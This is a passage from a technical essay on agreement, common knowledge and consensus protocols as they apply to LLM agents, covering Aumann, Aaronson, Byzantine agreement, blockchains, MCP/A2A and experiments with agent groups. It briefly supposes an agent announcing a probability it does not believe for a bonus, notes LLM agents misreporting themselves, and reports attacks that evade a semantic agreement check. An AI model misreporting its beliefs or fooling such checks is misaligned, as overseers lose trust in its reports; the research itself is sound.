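The nine-state example assumes that each announcement becomes common knowledge immediately. If A and B are even slightly unsure how long messages take, they never gain ordinary common knowledge of each other's probabilities, however many they exchange. The announcements still rule out the same states when they arrive, and both agents still end at 1/3. But Aumann's theorem doesn't explain their agreement, because its third premise is false.

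Gonczarowski and Moses recover the explanation with event-based common knowledge, which is defined by what each agent knows when its own event occurs. They first show that agents can reach it if every message arrives, each message quotes the clock readings in the message it answers, and there are finitely many possible starting conditions. Under these conditions, every run has a reading on A's clock and a reading on B's clock after which the contents of all further messages, including any probabilities, are event-based common knowledge between A at its reading and B at its own.

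Under their agreement theorem, A's probability at its event equals B's probability at its event if the two probabilities are event-based common knowledge. The proof is Aumann's, with whole runs in place of states. Let C be the set of runs in which this common knowledge holds. Both events happen in every run in C, though perhaps at different times. The local histories that A might have at its event divide up C, and A's probability is the same in each of them, so it equals the share of C in which the event being judged occurs. B's probability equals the same share by the same argument.

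The theorem requires each agent's event to happen at most once in a run. It also covers only facts that are either true throughout a run or false throughout it. Suppose A sends a message on a rainy Monday, and B receives it on a sunny Tuesday. A can be certain that it is raining today and B can be certain that it isn't, even though both opinions are event-based common knowledge. For the theorem to apply, their opinions would have to be about a fact that doesn't change during the run, such as whether it rains on Monday.

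If messages can get lost, A's event may happen without B's, and the theorem doesn't apply. The agents may still have common p-belief about their probabilities. Monderer and Samet showed that if they do, the probabilities can differ by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as p approaches 1.

### How many messages agreement takes

Exchanging probabilities could in principle take absurdly long when there are many states. Aaronson suspected that this was why honest, rational people disagree, but proved that it isn't. Suppose two Bayesians with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. After at most

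1/(δε²)

messages, their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within 0.25 with probability 0.75, they need at most 64 messages. To get within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on how much either agent knows.

The proof amounts to tracking how the average squared error of the latest estimate falls. In the nine-state example, the error averaged over all nine states is 4/27 for A's first announcement, 3/27 for B's reply, and 2/27 for each of the last two announcements. Each fall equals the average squared difference between the new estimate and the one before it. So as long as the agents' estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message reduces the error by more than δε². The error can't start above 1 or end below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such reductions.

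Announcing an exact probability could take many digits, but Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. Each agent reports only whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an imaginary onlooker who has heard every message but has no private information. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), though the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

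Agents can sometimes agree faster by sharing evidence than by announcing their current estimates. Aaronson constructs a case where each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another, so the agents need nearly 1/ε² messages. In the same case, they could agree after two messages by sending each other some of their evidence with random errors deliberately added.

Computing the announcements is much harder than sending them. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power send messages nobody could distinguish from those of ideal Bayesians. Its running time doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that quantity is a billion if δ and ε are both 0.1. Aaronson accepts that this isn't practical. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists efficient computation as an open question, along with when the estimate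 agents agree on is approximately correct.

Aaronson's result does not settle that last question because it uses the agents' own prior to calculate the probability that they will agree. If that prior is wrong, all we know is that both agents expect to agree.

### Agreement without a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2024) replaces the common prior and Bayesian updating with a condition on the agents' track records. Each day, a model and a person discuss a new case. They take turns predicting a number between 0 and 1 until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

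The condition is called conversation calibration. On the days when the person said 0.4 in one round and the model answered 0.7 in the next, the outcomes should average 0.7. The same should hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the person's answers to the model. In practice, each agent sorts the other's predictions into narrow ranges and allows for some error.

Conversation calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose A gives an 80% chance on each of 100 days and the event happens on 80 of them, so A is calibrated in the ordinary sense. But if the event happens on all 50 days when B has just said 90%, and on only 30 of the 50 days when B has just said 30%, then A is ignoring useful information from B and isn't conversation-calibrated.

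If both parties meet the condition, then on a fraction 1 − δ of days they agree within 1/(δε² − β) rounds, where β is an error term that shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows. The reason is much the same as in Aaronson's proof. Whenever the latest prediction differs from the previous one by ε or more, it is right on average, so the squared error falls.

The parties can also exchange recommended actions. They stop when each judges from its own forecast that the other's recommendation is within ε of the best.

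| Result | What the agents need | Limit on messages | Limit if ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | a common prior and Bayesian updating | 1/(δε²) | 1,000 |
| Collina and colleagues, predictions | conversation calibration | close to 1/(δε²) | about 1,000 |
| Collina and colleagues, actions | a similar condition for actions | close to 1/(δε) | about 100 |

In the last two rows, δ is a share of actual days, which is more useful than a probability under the agents' own prior, but the agents need a long series of cases with known outcomes. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model conversation-calibrated, but it needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, or a billion if ε and δ are both 0.1. That is a worst-case guarantee, and a model might do well much sooner. Still, the method suits two agents that make thousands of forecasts an hour better than two that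 must decide once whether to change databases.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on many objectives at once, such as honesty and privacy. The model has N agents and M objectives, and each objective assigns a score to each of D possible states. The agents are Bayesians with different priors, and ν measures how far apart the priors are, but Nayebi assumes that the agents have common knowledge of how each agent's information divides up the states.

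The table gives the number of bits that agents need in the worst case, ignoring constant factors.

| Which protocols the limit covers | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that bring the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first construct a common prior, with a limit on how much each bit can reveal | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

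Nayebi also proves that the agents can succeed with a number of messages of the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Nayebi concludes from these results that encoding "all human values" in AI systems is intractable, and that people should choose a small set of objectives. The general limit only weakly supports this conclusion. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, which is a lot for people but very little for computers. It becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of objectives is enormous, such as one for every state.

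The limit that includes D is much more serious. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about 10³⁰. But this limit applies to agents who first reconcile their priors, so it is mainly an argument against reaching agreement that way. Nayebi reasons that people should avoid any approach that is inefficient even for ideal reasoners. That is sensible, but Nayebi's ideal reasoners never find out whether their forecasts came true. Real agents often do, and Collina and colleagues show how much they can gain from it.

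### Whether AI agents meet the premises

Instances of one model come closest to having a common prior. Aaronson argues that if two people's priors seem to differ, something must have caused the difference, and their priors were the same before it took effect, so the difference comes from experience. Finding that shared prior for people means going back to their genes and beyond, but for two copies of a model it only means going back to the weights, which were identical before either copy read its prompt.

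It is more doubtful that the copies update as Bayesians. A Bayesian changes its opinion only in response to evidence, and by the amount its earlier probabilities implied. In the game with the light, GPT-5.2's view of what the light meant seemed to depend on which animal it had seen, though seeing a cat is no evidence that a partner will take the light to mean "cat". Likewise, if A's prompt calls for caution and B's calls for speed, the two may give different probabilities after reading identical logs. Randomness in a model's answers is less of a problem in theory, since Aaronson proves that ideal agents still reach agreement when they add a suitable amount of noise to their messages.

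Even copies that updated perfectly could share a mistaken prior. If the model is too optimistic about new databases, A and B will soon agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement between two models that tend to make different mistakes.

Models from different developers have no obvious common starting point. Going back to before training doesn't help, because a network with random weights has no opinions about databases. Training on much of the same text may bring the models' priors close together, and the mathematician Ziv Hellman proved in 2013 that if two priors are close enough, opinions that are common knowledge can differ only slightly. But a model's prior over every relevant state is hard to measure, so an operator would do better to check how the models' forecasts have turned out.

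The theorem also concerns what agents believe, which may differ from what they announce. A and B have no reason to mislead each other if they want the same outcome. But if A earned a bonus for every completed migration, it might announce 95% while believing 60%. LLM agents can also give inaccurate accounts of themselves without a motive to mislead, like the philosophers at the table who didn't always do what they had announced.

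Conversation calibration partly avoids this problem because it doesn't require forecasts to be sincere. If the database passes its test on 70% of the days when A says 0.7, B can use the number whatever A believes. However, A could still have a good record on routine forecasts and lie about an important one.

### Whether models that debate are updating or conforming

In multi-agent debate, two or more language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. When they converge, a judge, often another model, checks the final answer. Collina and colleagues suggest that their theory could help explain why such models reach a consensus and become more accurate, but they haven't tested this.

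Convergence alone is very weak evidence that the models are reasoning as the theory requires. Aaronson notes that two agents who ignored all their evidence and always answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. Models may also converge because each gives way when another disagrees.

The nine-state example shows how compromising differs from updating. A starts at 1/3 and B at 1/2, so a compromise would have them meet halfway at 5/12. No evidence in the example could justify that answer, because there are only nine states, all equally likely, and a Bayesian's probability is therefore always a fraction with a denominator of at most nine. Instead, A should stay at 1/3 and B should move to 1/3.

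More generally, when a Bayesian tells her estimate to another who shares her prior, she should expect his next estimate to equal hers on average, according to a result of the economist Robin Hanson that Aaronson uses. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. If Bob predictably moved to 15% out of politeness, he wouldn't be updating as a Bayesian who shares her prior.

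This suggests a test for LLM debates. Over many questions on which A has just said 90%, B's replies should average 90%. Researchers can also check whether B's changes improve its accuracy. Suppose B moves from 50% to 90% on 100 questions. If the answer is yes on 90 of them, B's average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop equal to the square of B's 0.4 change. If the answer is yes on only 50, B's error rises to 0.41, and B has been conforming. The group's final accuracy distinguishes these cases less reliably, because averaging several noisy answers can improve accuracy even if no agent has learned from another.

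Another test is to tell A truthfully that B's answer was drawn at random. A should then ignore the answer, so if A moves towards it, A is conforming. If B is a copy of A that has read exactly the same documents, B's answer can help A catch an error in its reasoning but gives A no further evidence about the world.

Debates have an advantage over exchanges of probabilities because the models can also share their evidence and arguments. For example, two agents who each hold one binary digit can tell each other the digits. But a wrong argument can also persuade a model, and the agreement theorems don't cover this possibility.

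### Agreeing in opinion and coordinating in action

Agents can have the same opinions and still fail to coordinate. A and B might have common knowledge that the new database is ready but both stay on the old one, because each expects the other to stay. The two agents that each need a disk can agree about everything and still choose the same disk. And if a group has to pick one of two equally good names for the new database, it has no evidence about which is right.

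Agents that only approximately agree can fail to coordinate when their actions depend on a threshold. Suppose an agent that switches also loses 9 if the database isn't ready, so that switching together is worthwhile only if the database is at least 90% likely to be ready. After a long exchange, A puts the chance at 91% and B at 89%. Their estimates differ by only two percentage points, but if each acts on its own, A switches alone and loses 9. Further messages may bring the estimates closer but still leave them on opposite sides of 90%. A and B would do better to decide in advance whose estimate they will both use.

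They can also coordinate without agreeing on the probability. If A puts the chance at 92% and B at 99%, both are willing to switch as long as each is confident enough that the other will. They don't need to find out whose estimate is closer to the truth. This is one reason it can be quicker to agree on an action than on a probability.

A bet appeals to both sides because their opinions differ. Suppose A thinks the database will probably pass its next test, B thinks it will probably fail, and they consider a bet at even odds. Each agent's willingness to bet is evidence against the other's prediction. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that if traders have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each expects to gain, private information alone gives them no reason to trade. Gonczarowski and Moses say that the result extends to traders who confirm a deal at different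 times, if they have event-based common knowledge that each expects to gain when it confirms. So if two copies of a model keep betting against each other on the same question, with no other reason to bet, at least one of the premises doesn't hold.

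## How groups of agents reach a joint decision

Suppose a third agent, C, now runs the service with A and B, and the three must choose between the old database and the new one. They don't have to move at the same moment, but they must all end up on the same database. This is the consensus problem again, now with three agents. Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014), in *Unbeatable Consensus*, give it three requirements:

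| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Termination | every agent that keeps working eventually decides |
| Validity | if all the agents start with the same preference, they decide on it |
| Agreement | all agents that keep working make the same decision |

In consensus, unlike in coordinated attack, the agents may decide at different times, and researchers usually assume that messages between working agents get through. The assumption about messages matters more, because consensus is also impossible when any message can get lost.

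Consensus is easy if nothing can fail. Each agent sends its preference to the others, waits for theirs and goes with the majority. Reaching agreement becomes difficult when an agent may crash or lie.

### When an agent may have crashed

Suppose A is waiting for C's vote. If C has crashed, A will wait forever. A could decide without C, but C may only have been slow, and B may have counted C's vote.

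In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus when messages and computations can take arbitrarily long and the agents have no synchronised clocks. This is true even if every message arrives exactly once and at most one agent crashes, because the other agents can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one.

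The proof begins with a row of starting preferences for A, B and C, in which neighbours differ in one agent's preference:

all stay — only A switches — A and B switch — all switch

Validity requires the agents to stay if they start at the left end of the row and to switch if they start at the right end. If the starting preferences always settled the outcome, two neighbouring starting points, which differ in only one agent's preference, would have different outcomes. But that agent may crash before it does anything. The others then can't tell the two starting points apart and must make the same decision in both. So from at least one starting point, the outcome depends on the order in which messages arrive or on which agent crashes.

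Fischer and his colleagues then show that the messages can always arrive in an order that keeps the outcome undecided. Otherwise, at some point, the outcome would depend on which of two steps came first. If different agents take those steps, the system reaches the same state in either order. If the same agent takes both, it may crash at that point, and the others have to decide without finding out which step came first. In both cases the outcome can't depend on the order, which is a contradiction. Repeating the argument produces a run in which every message arrives, no agent crashes, and no agent ever decides.

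One such run is enough to break a guarantee of termination, but it may be extremely unlikely. Fischer and colleagues suggest getting around their result by making realistic assumptions about timing or by requiring termination only with probability 1. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* takes the first approach, with protocols for networks where limits on delay exist but agents may not know them, or where the limits hold only after some unknown time.

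The timing problem is worse for LLM agents because their reasoning time varies so much. An operator could count an agent as abstaining if it hasn't voted within five minutes. But agent C's vote may reach A just before the deadline and B just after it. The rule works if a single program determines whether each vote was on time, or if the protocol keeps decisions consistent even when agents disagree about who was late.

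### When an agent may lie

A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, which includes telling different agents different things. The classic result is that N agents can guarantee agreement despite f Byzantine agents only if N is at least 3f + 1. Three agents therefore can't guarantee agreement if even one of them is Byzantine.

To see why, suppose C tells A and B which database to use, and they then compare what they heard. C tells A to switch, but B reports that C said to stay. A can't tell whether C told them different things or B is lying. If B is lying, C is honest and A must follow C's instruction, so A switches. By the same reasoning, B must stay if C told it to stay and A reports the opposite. So if C is the liar and tells A to switch and B to stay, each follows the instruction it received and they end up disagreeing.

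This argument assumes that B can't prove what C said. If C signs its messages, B can show A the signed instruction to stay, and A will see that C has signed two conflicting instructions. Borcherding notes in *Partially Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* that protocols in which agents sign every message can tolerate more faults.

When message delays have no known limit, the same bound applies even with signatures. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) uses the bound in this setting. The agents can't wait for everyone, because f of them may stay silent forever. With four agents and one liar, they can require three signatures on a decision. Any two sets of three share at least two agents, and at least one of those is honest and won't sign conflicting decisions. With three agents, they can wait for only two signatures, and two different pairs may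 share only the liar, who can sign conflicting decisions.

### Deciding at the same moment

Some groups need both consensus and simultaneity, so that whenever one working agent decides, all the other working agents make the same decision at the same time. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) gives the examples of releasing stock market information fairly and coordinating the actuators in an aircraft.

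Dwork and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, showed that agents that can crash need common knowledge to switch together. An agent decides to switch only when the agents still working have common knowledge that they are all deciding to switch and that at least one agent originally preferred to. The proof resembles the one for the generals, but here the agents may not know who is still working, so each level of the hierarchy refers to "every agent still working", whoever they are.

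Reaching this state takes time. Halpern notes that if agents communicate in synchronised rounds and up to t of them may crash, simultaneous agreement takes t + 1 rounds even when none do. Crashes can make it faster. If t is 3 and three agents crash in the first round before sending anything, each survivor sees three silent agents and knows that no more can fail. The survivors tell each other this in the second round and can decide at the end of it, two rounds earlier than if nobody had crashed. An adversary that wants to delay the decision should therefore crash at most one agent per round.

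### Deciding eventually

If the agents can decide at different times, they need much less. Castañeda and colleagues derive two conditions for an agent to decide to switch. It must know that some agent originally preferred to switch, and that no agent still working has decided, or is deciding, to stay.

Their first protocol favours one of the two options, say staying. An agent decides to stay as soon as it knows that any agent prefers to stay. If A prefers to stay, it decides before it has sent or received a message. Its preference is still private at that point, so the group can't have common knowledge of it.

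An agent that prefers to switch may have to wait before deciding. If A hears from everyone in the first round and they all prefer to switch, A can decide at once. But if C is silent, C may have told B that it prefers to stay and then crashed before telling A. A then has to wait until it can rule out every chain of messages that might have carried such a preference to another working agent. If k agents crash, the rest decide within k + 1 rounds. With t = 3 and no crashes, all the agents decide within one round, whereas simultaneous agreement would take four.

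The risk of this speed is that A may decide, act on its decision and crash before telling anyone, and the others may then decide differently. The definition of consensus above permits this, because it covers only agents that keep working. A stricter version, called uniform consensus, forbids any two agents from deciding differently, even if one crashes soon after deciding. A and B should use the stricter version if deciding to switch means deleting the old database, because the database would stay deleted even if the agent that deleted it crashed and the other decided not to switch.

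In 2001 Halpern, Moses and Waarts used a state they called continual common knowledge to characterise the fastest protocols for eventual agreement. Its levels concern what agents know at all times in a run, rather than at one moment as in ordinary common knowledge, so it would be misleading to call it simply a weaker form. Castañeda and colleagues later found an error in the 2001 paper's proof that one of its example protocols was as fast as possible, but the general analysis still holds. Agents can use simpler tests to decide correctly, without working out whether they have continual common knowledge.

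Common knowledge can still help agents decide sooner. *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2023) studies faulty agents that fail to send some of their messages. Suppose C prefers to stay but tells nobody for several rounds, then tells only B. If B decided to stay on hearing this, it could contradict A, which may be deciding to switch in the same round. B should therefore act on a late report only if it came through a chain of agents that decided to stay one after another in consecutive rounds. With this rule, the agents always reach agreement without common knowledge. But if they exchange everything they have learned, they sometimes gain common knowledge of which agents are working properly, and can then decide earlier.

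### What a shared log adds

Agents can also coordinate through a shared record. In the shared-memory system that Halpern and Moses describe, anything one processor knows is common knowledge, because all the processors have the same information.

In practice, each agent works from the version of the log it last read. This is always true of an LLM agent, because that version is what its context holds. If A has read 57 entries and B has read 56, A knows what entry 57 contains but doesn't know whether B does, so the levels of knowledge are distinct again.

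A log that keeps its entries in a fixed order is still very useful, because the agents can use their position in it instead of a shared clock. Whenever B reaches entry 57, it finds exactly what A found there. If both are certain to read that far, the entry's contents are event-based common knowledge between A and B, each at the moment it reads the entry.

Suppose A writes "switch" to the log at about the moment B writes "cancel", and both follow the rule that the first entry counts. The log puts one entry before the other, so the agents make the same decision even if they read the log an hour apart. This solves the consensus problem for the agents, but the machines that store the log must solve it for every new entry. Fischer and colleagues proved that the log can stall if those machines have no reliable limits on timing.

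Some logs give a weaker guarantee than this. *The Weakest Failure Detector for Eventual Consistency* (2015) contrasts a consistent service, in which every copy goes through the same sequence of states, with an eventually consistent one, in which the copies agree only after some unknown time. Until then, A may see "switch" first while B sees "cancel" first. A can't tell whether the order in its copy is final, so it shouldn't take an irreversible step based on that order.

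### What a blockchain lets agents know

A blockchain is a shared log that agents maintain together without trusting any one of them to keep it. Different agents can have different versions at a given moment, and recent entries may later disappear. In Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, the agents' knowledge depends on two properties:

- **Consistency.** If an honest agent leaves out the last T entries of its ledger, the rest will be the beginning of every honest agent's ledger from then on.
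- **Growth.** If an honest agent's ledger has a certain length now, every honest agent's ledger will be at least that long after a time Δ.

Suppose T is 6, and entry 90 records that the new database passed its tests. A's ledger has 100 entries, so A can treat the first 94 as settled. By consistency, B's ledger also begins with those 94 entries. But if B has only those 94, entry 90 is among its last six, and B can't treat it as settled until its ledger grows. Growth ensures that B will have at least 100 entries within Δ, and B can then treat entry 90 as settled too.

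Together, the two properties give honest agents a delayed form of common knowledge. Within Δ, and at all times after that, every honest agent will know that entry 90 is settled. Each will also know that within a further Δ every honest agent will know this, and so on. The knowledge has to persist because agents who join later also need to know about the entry.

Halpern and Pass apply this to two people who want to sign a contract if some event appears on the ledger. Each loses an unlimited amount by signing alone. Signing upon seeing that the event is settled is an equilibrium if the contract allows enough time between the signatures. Suppose an agent alone on the new database loses 9 per hour and Δ is two minutes. If A and B each switch when they see that entry 90 is settled, they switch at most two minutes apart, and the first to switch loses at most 0.3.

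The ledger alone doesn't let A and B switch at the same instant. A shared clock can help. In Halpern and Pass's example, attorneys require signatures by 11:30 for a contract that takes effect at noon. If everyone receives the attorneys' confirmation within five minutes, it is common knowledge at noon that the contract is in force. This works because the attorneys alone judge whether the signatures were on time. If A and B each checked whether an entry had settled by 11:30, the entry might settle just before the deadline in A's ledger and just after it in B's.

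No known blockchain protocol guarantees both consistency and growth. Bitcoin's protocol provides them with high probability if most participants are honest and the difficulty of adding entries suits the network's delays. The agents' knowledge is therefore conditional on the run being one where the protocol works, and an honest agent may occasionally see evidence that it isn't. Consistency and growth also don't ensure that an agent can get its own entry onto the ledger, which requires a separate guarantee.

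### What MCP and A2A provide

Two standards for LLM agents leave developers to work out much of how agents reach a joint decision. The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) connects agents to tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let servers resume a broken connection and redeliver messages that might have been lost. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed this feature from MCP's standard web transport. Now, if the stream carrying a response breaks, the client loses the request in progress and has to send it again with a new ID.

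Suppose A asks a tool to move the users to the new database and the connection breaks before the tool replies. A can't tell whether the tool has moved them. If A repeats the request, the repeat has a new ID, so the tool may treat it as a new request and carry it out again. A developer can prevent this by including the same operation number in both requests and having the tool ignore any number it has already processed.

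The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has one-way messages called notifications, which the receiver must not answer. A client talking to a program on the same machine cancels a request with a notification, so it gets no confirmation that the cancellation arrived in time. The lack of a reply isn't always a drawback, since A and B coordinated better in the electronic mail game when nobody acknowledged the message.

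In A2A, each task has a unique ID and moves through a defined series of states, so two agents can refer to the same task after a connection fails. The agent doing the work can stream updates or send them to a web address that the client provides. But Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* lists both as optional capabilities, so the client has to check which ones the other agent supports before relying on either.

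Both standards describe exchanges between a client and a server or remote agent. Even if every exchange delivered its messages in order, agents in a larger group could still see events in different orders. B might receive "switch" from A before "cancel" from C, while a fourth agent received them in the reverse order. Agents that need a common order have to get it from a log or a consensus protocol.

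### Whether language models reach agreement

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether LLM agents can reach consensus without being given a protocol. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round the agents sent each other a number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if they all held the same number and one of the honest agents had started with it.

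The researchers ran 600 games without Byzantine agents, using two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Games without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a prompt mentioning possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with no such mention | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

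No theorem rules out a perfect score here, because every message arrived, the rounds were synchronised and nobody was trying to disrupt the group. If each agent had announced its starting number in the first round and then adopted the lowest number announced, the group would have succeeded every time. The agents themselves caused the failures, often by running out of rounds before they converged. Warning them about Byzantine agents made this worse, even though there were none.

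The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones. Success fell further, again mostly because the groups ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. The voting rule probably contributed to the timeouts. With four Byzantine agents, the group had twelve members and needed eight votes to stop. If the Byzantine agents never voted to stop, all eight honest agents had to do so in the same round.

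No protocol can guarantee that the chosen number came from an honest agent if even one member is Byzantine. Suppose nine agents announce nine different numbers and settle on 17. The agent that announced 17 may be the Byzantine one, even if it otherwise behaved exactly like an honest agent. This theoretical limit applies to these games but explains few of the failures, because it would lead to an invalid consensus, which was rare, and not to a group that never finishes.

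In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Some of the Byzantine agents pushed the numbers up and the others pushed them down. Groups often failed with far fewer Byzantine agents than the 3f + 1 bound allows, and giving the groups more rounds didn't reliably help.

The researchers then added a filter from classical consensus theory. To handle up to f Byzantine agents, software removes the f highest and f lowest numbers before each honest agent sees the list. At the main setting for randomness in the model's output, with two Byzantine agents, groups agreed in one of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. A filter set for six Byzantine agents raised success from 60% to 100% even when no Byzantine agents were present, so the filter seems to help partly by giving the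 models a narrower range to choose from.

The filter kept working with more Byzantine agents than the 3f + 1 bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their Byzantine agents proposed extreme numbers, which are easy to remove, and that a cleverer adversary could stay within the honest range. The bound is also a poor guide to these results because it applies when liars can tell different agents different things, and in both experiments a Byzantine agent sent everyone the same number. When all the agents can see the same list, they can agree in one round by taking its median, however many of them are Byzantine, though the median might be a bad choice if the liars are in the majority.

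These results come from small models, and the difference between the two Qwen models suggests that stronger ones would do better. But much larger models still deadlocked in DPBench's five-philosopher game. For a real decision, it would be safer to have the models propose options and ordinary software choose between them by a fixed rule.

### Agreeing on words and agreeing on meaning

Classical consensus protocols ensure that agents decide on the same string of characters, but not that they mean the same thing by it. Two agents may both sign the statement "the migration is complete" when one means that the data have been copied and the other means that the users have moved. The protocols also treat two differently worded sentences as different values, even if they mean the same thing.

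Xu and Ounis tried to certify that agents agree on meaning. In their system, each agent gives a verdict on a claim along with its reasons, and a program converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If enough agents give the same verdict for sufficiently similar reasons, they sign a record of both. Otherwise they may sign the verdict alone, or the round ends without a decision.

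Checking the agents' reasons doesn't make the verdict more secure. Xu and Ounis prove that whenever the number of agents giving similar reasons is large enough to guarantee a valid verdict, the verdict leads by more than f votes, so a signed majority vote would also guarantee it. In their tests, the two methods reached decisions on exactly the same tasks.

The check on the reasons was also easy to evade, and about 90% of the attacks designed to do so succeeded. Honest agents explained themselves so differently that their responses were often further from the group's centre than those of an attacker who gave the right verdict for bad reasons. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a simpler test based on the words in each response caught 38–80% of attacks, while the program that represented meaning caught 0–8%.

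A stricter output format helped more than a better way of measuring similarity. It reduced the variation among honest agents about twentyfold without changing how far the attacks stood out. A and B could also use a stricter format, replacing "the migration is complete" with separate fields for whether the data have been copied, whether the copy has passed its checks and whether the users have moved.

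Xu and Ounis also found a flaw in their own voting rule. In one example, five honest agents think there isn't enough evidence for a claim and three think the evidence supports it. Two Byzantine agents side with the three, which ties the vote at five each. The published rule breaks ties in favour of "supported", and five similar responses are enough for a certificate, so the group certifies the view of the honest minority. Xu and Ounis fixed this by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote.

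## How agents can exchange binding commitments

Suppose A now acts for a company that wants a year of database hosting, and B acts for a firm that sells hosting at $10,000 a year. Both can sign a contract digitally, by attaching a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each wants to be bound only if the other is. Otherwise, B could take A's commitment and still sell the capacity to someone else, or B could keep the capacity free for A's company and never be paid.

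The agent that signs first takes a risk. Asokan (1998), in *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, gives the example of a traveller who sends an airline a signed booking request and hears nothing back. She may have to pay for two seats if she books with another airline, and may have no seat if she doesn't.

Changing the wording of the contract doesn't help. If it takes effect as soon as B countersigns, A can't tell whether it is bound after sending its signature. If it takes effect only when B's countersigned copy reaches A, B is the one who can't tell. Each further acknowledgement only leaves the other agent uncertain instead, as it did for the two generals.

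The generals could trust each other, but A and B would have a problem even if every message arrived within a second, because B can choose not to send one.

Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, set two requirements for exchanging signatures. Fairness means that either both agents end up with the other's signature or neither does. Timeliness means that an honest agent can always end the exchange without the other's help. A property owner could achieve fairness without timeliness by sending a buyer a signed letter that, once the buyer signs it too, transfers the property and obliges the buyer to pay. But the buyer might wait for years, and meanwhile the owner couldn't sell to anyone else or know whether she still owned the property.

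### Why two agents can't manage it alone

Even and Yacobi argued in 1980 that two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange of signatures by themselves. Suppose agents A and B take turns sending messages, and message 7, from B, is the first that lets A produce B's signature. B learns nothing from its own message, so a different message must first let B produce A's signature. If that message comes earlier, B can stop before sending message 7. If it comes later, A can stop after receiving message 7. Either way, one agent can get the other's signature without giving its own.

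The argument assumes that either agent may cheat and that no third party is involved. It also assumes that the recipient can't compute even a single bit of the signature until one message completes it. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) describes the result as covering protocols of this kind.

Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that even two honest agents can't guarantee fair exchange if messages can take arbitrarily long and one agent may crash. If they could, they could also reach consensus, which Fischer and colleagues had shown to be impossible under those conditions. Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out that this result and the impossibility result for dishonest agents don't imply each other, since one rests on timing and the other on cheating. So neither a fast network nor an honest B is enough by itself to guarantee A a fair exchange.

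Despite this link, the two problems are not equally hard. *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) shows that some kinds of information about which agents have crashed make fair exchange possible but not consensus, and that others do the reverse.

### Flipping a coin over a network

Two agents, A and B, who want the same disk might agree to flip a coin for it. A picks a random bit and sends it in locked form. B then sends a random bit, and A unlocks its bit. If the bits match, the result is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

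But A sees the result before B does. Suppose A wants 0 and quits whenever the result is 1. B then has to choose a result without A, say by flipping its own coin. The original result is 0 half the time, and B's own flip gives 0 in half of the remaining cases, so B ends up with 0 in 75% of cases.

More rounds reduce this advantage but can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that if two agents who follow an r-round protocol agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, one of them can shift the probability of some result for the other by at least

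ε/(4r + 1).

If honest agents always agree, ε is 1/2. The shift is then at least 1/82 with ten rounds and 1/802 with a hundred.

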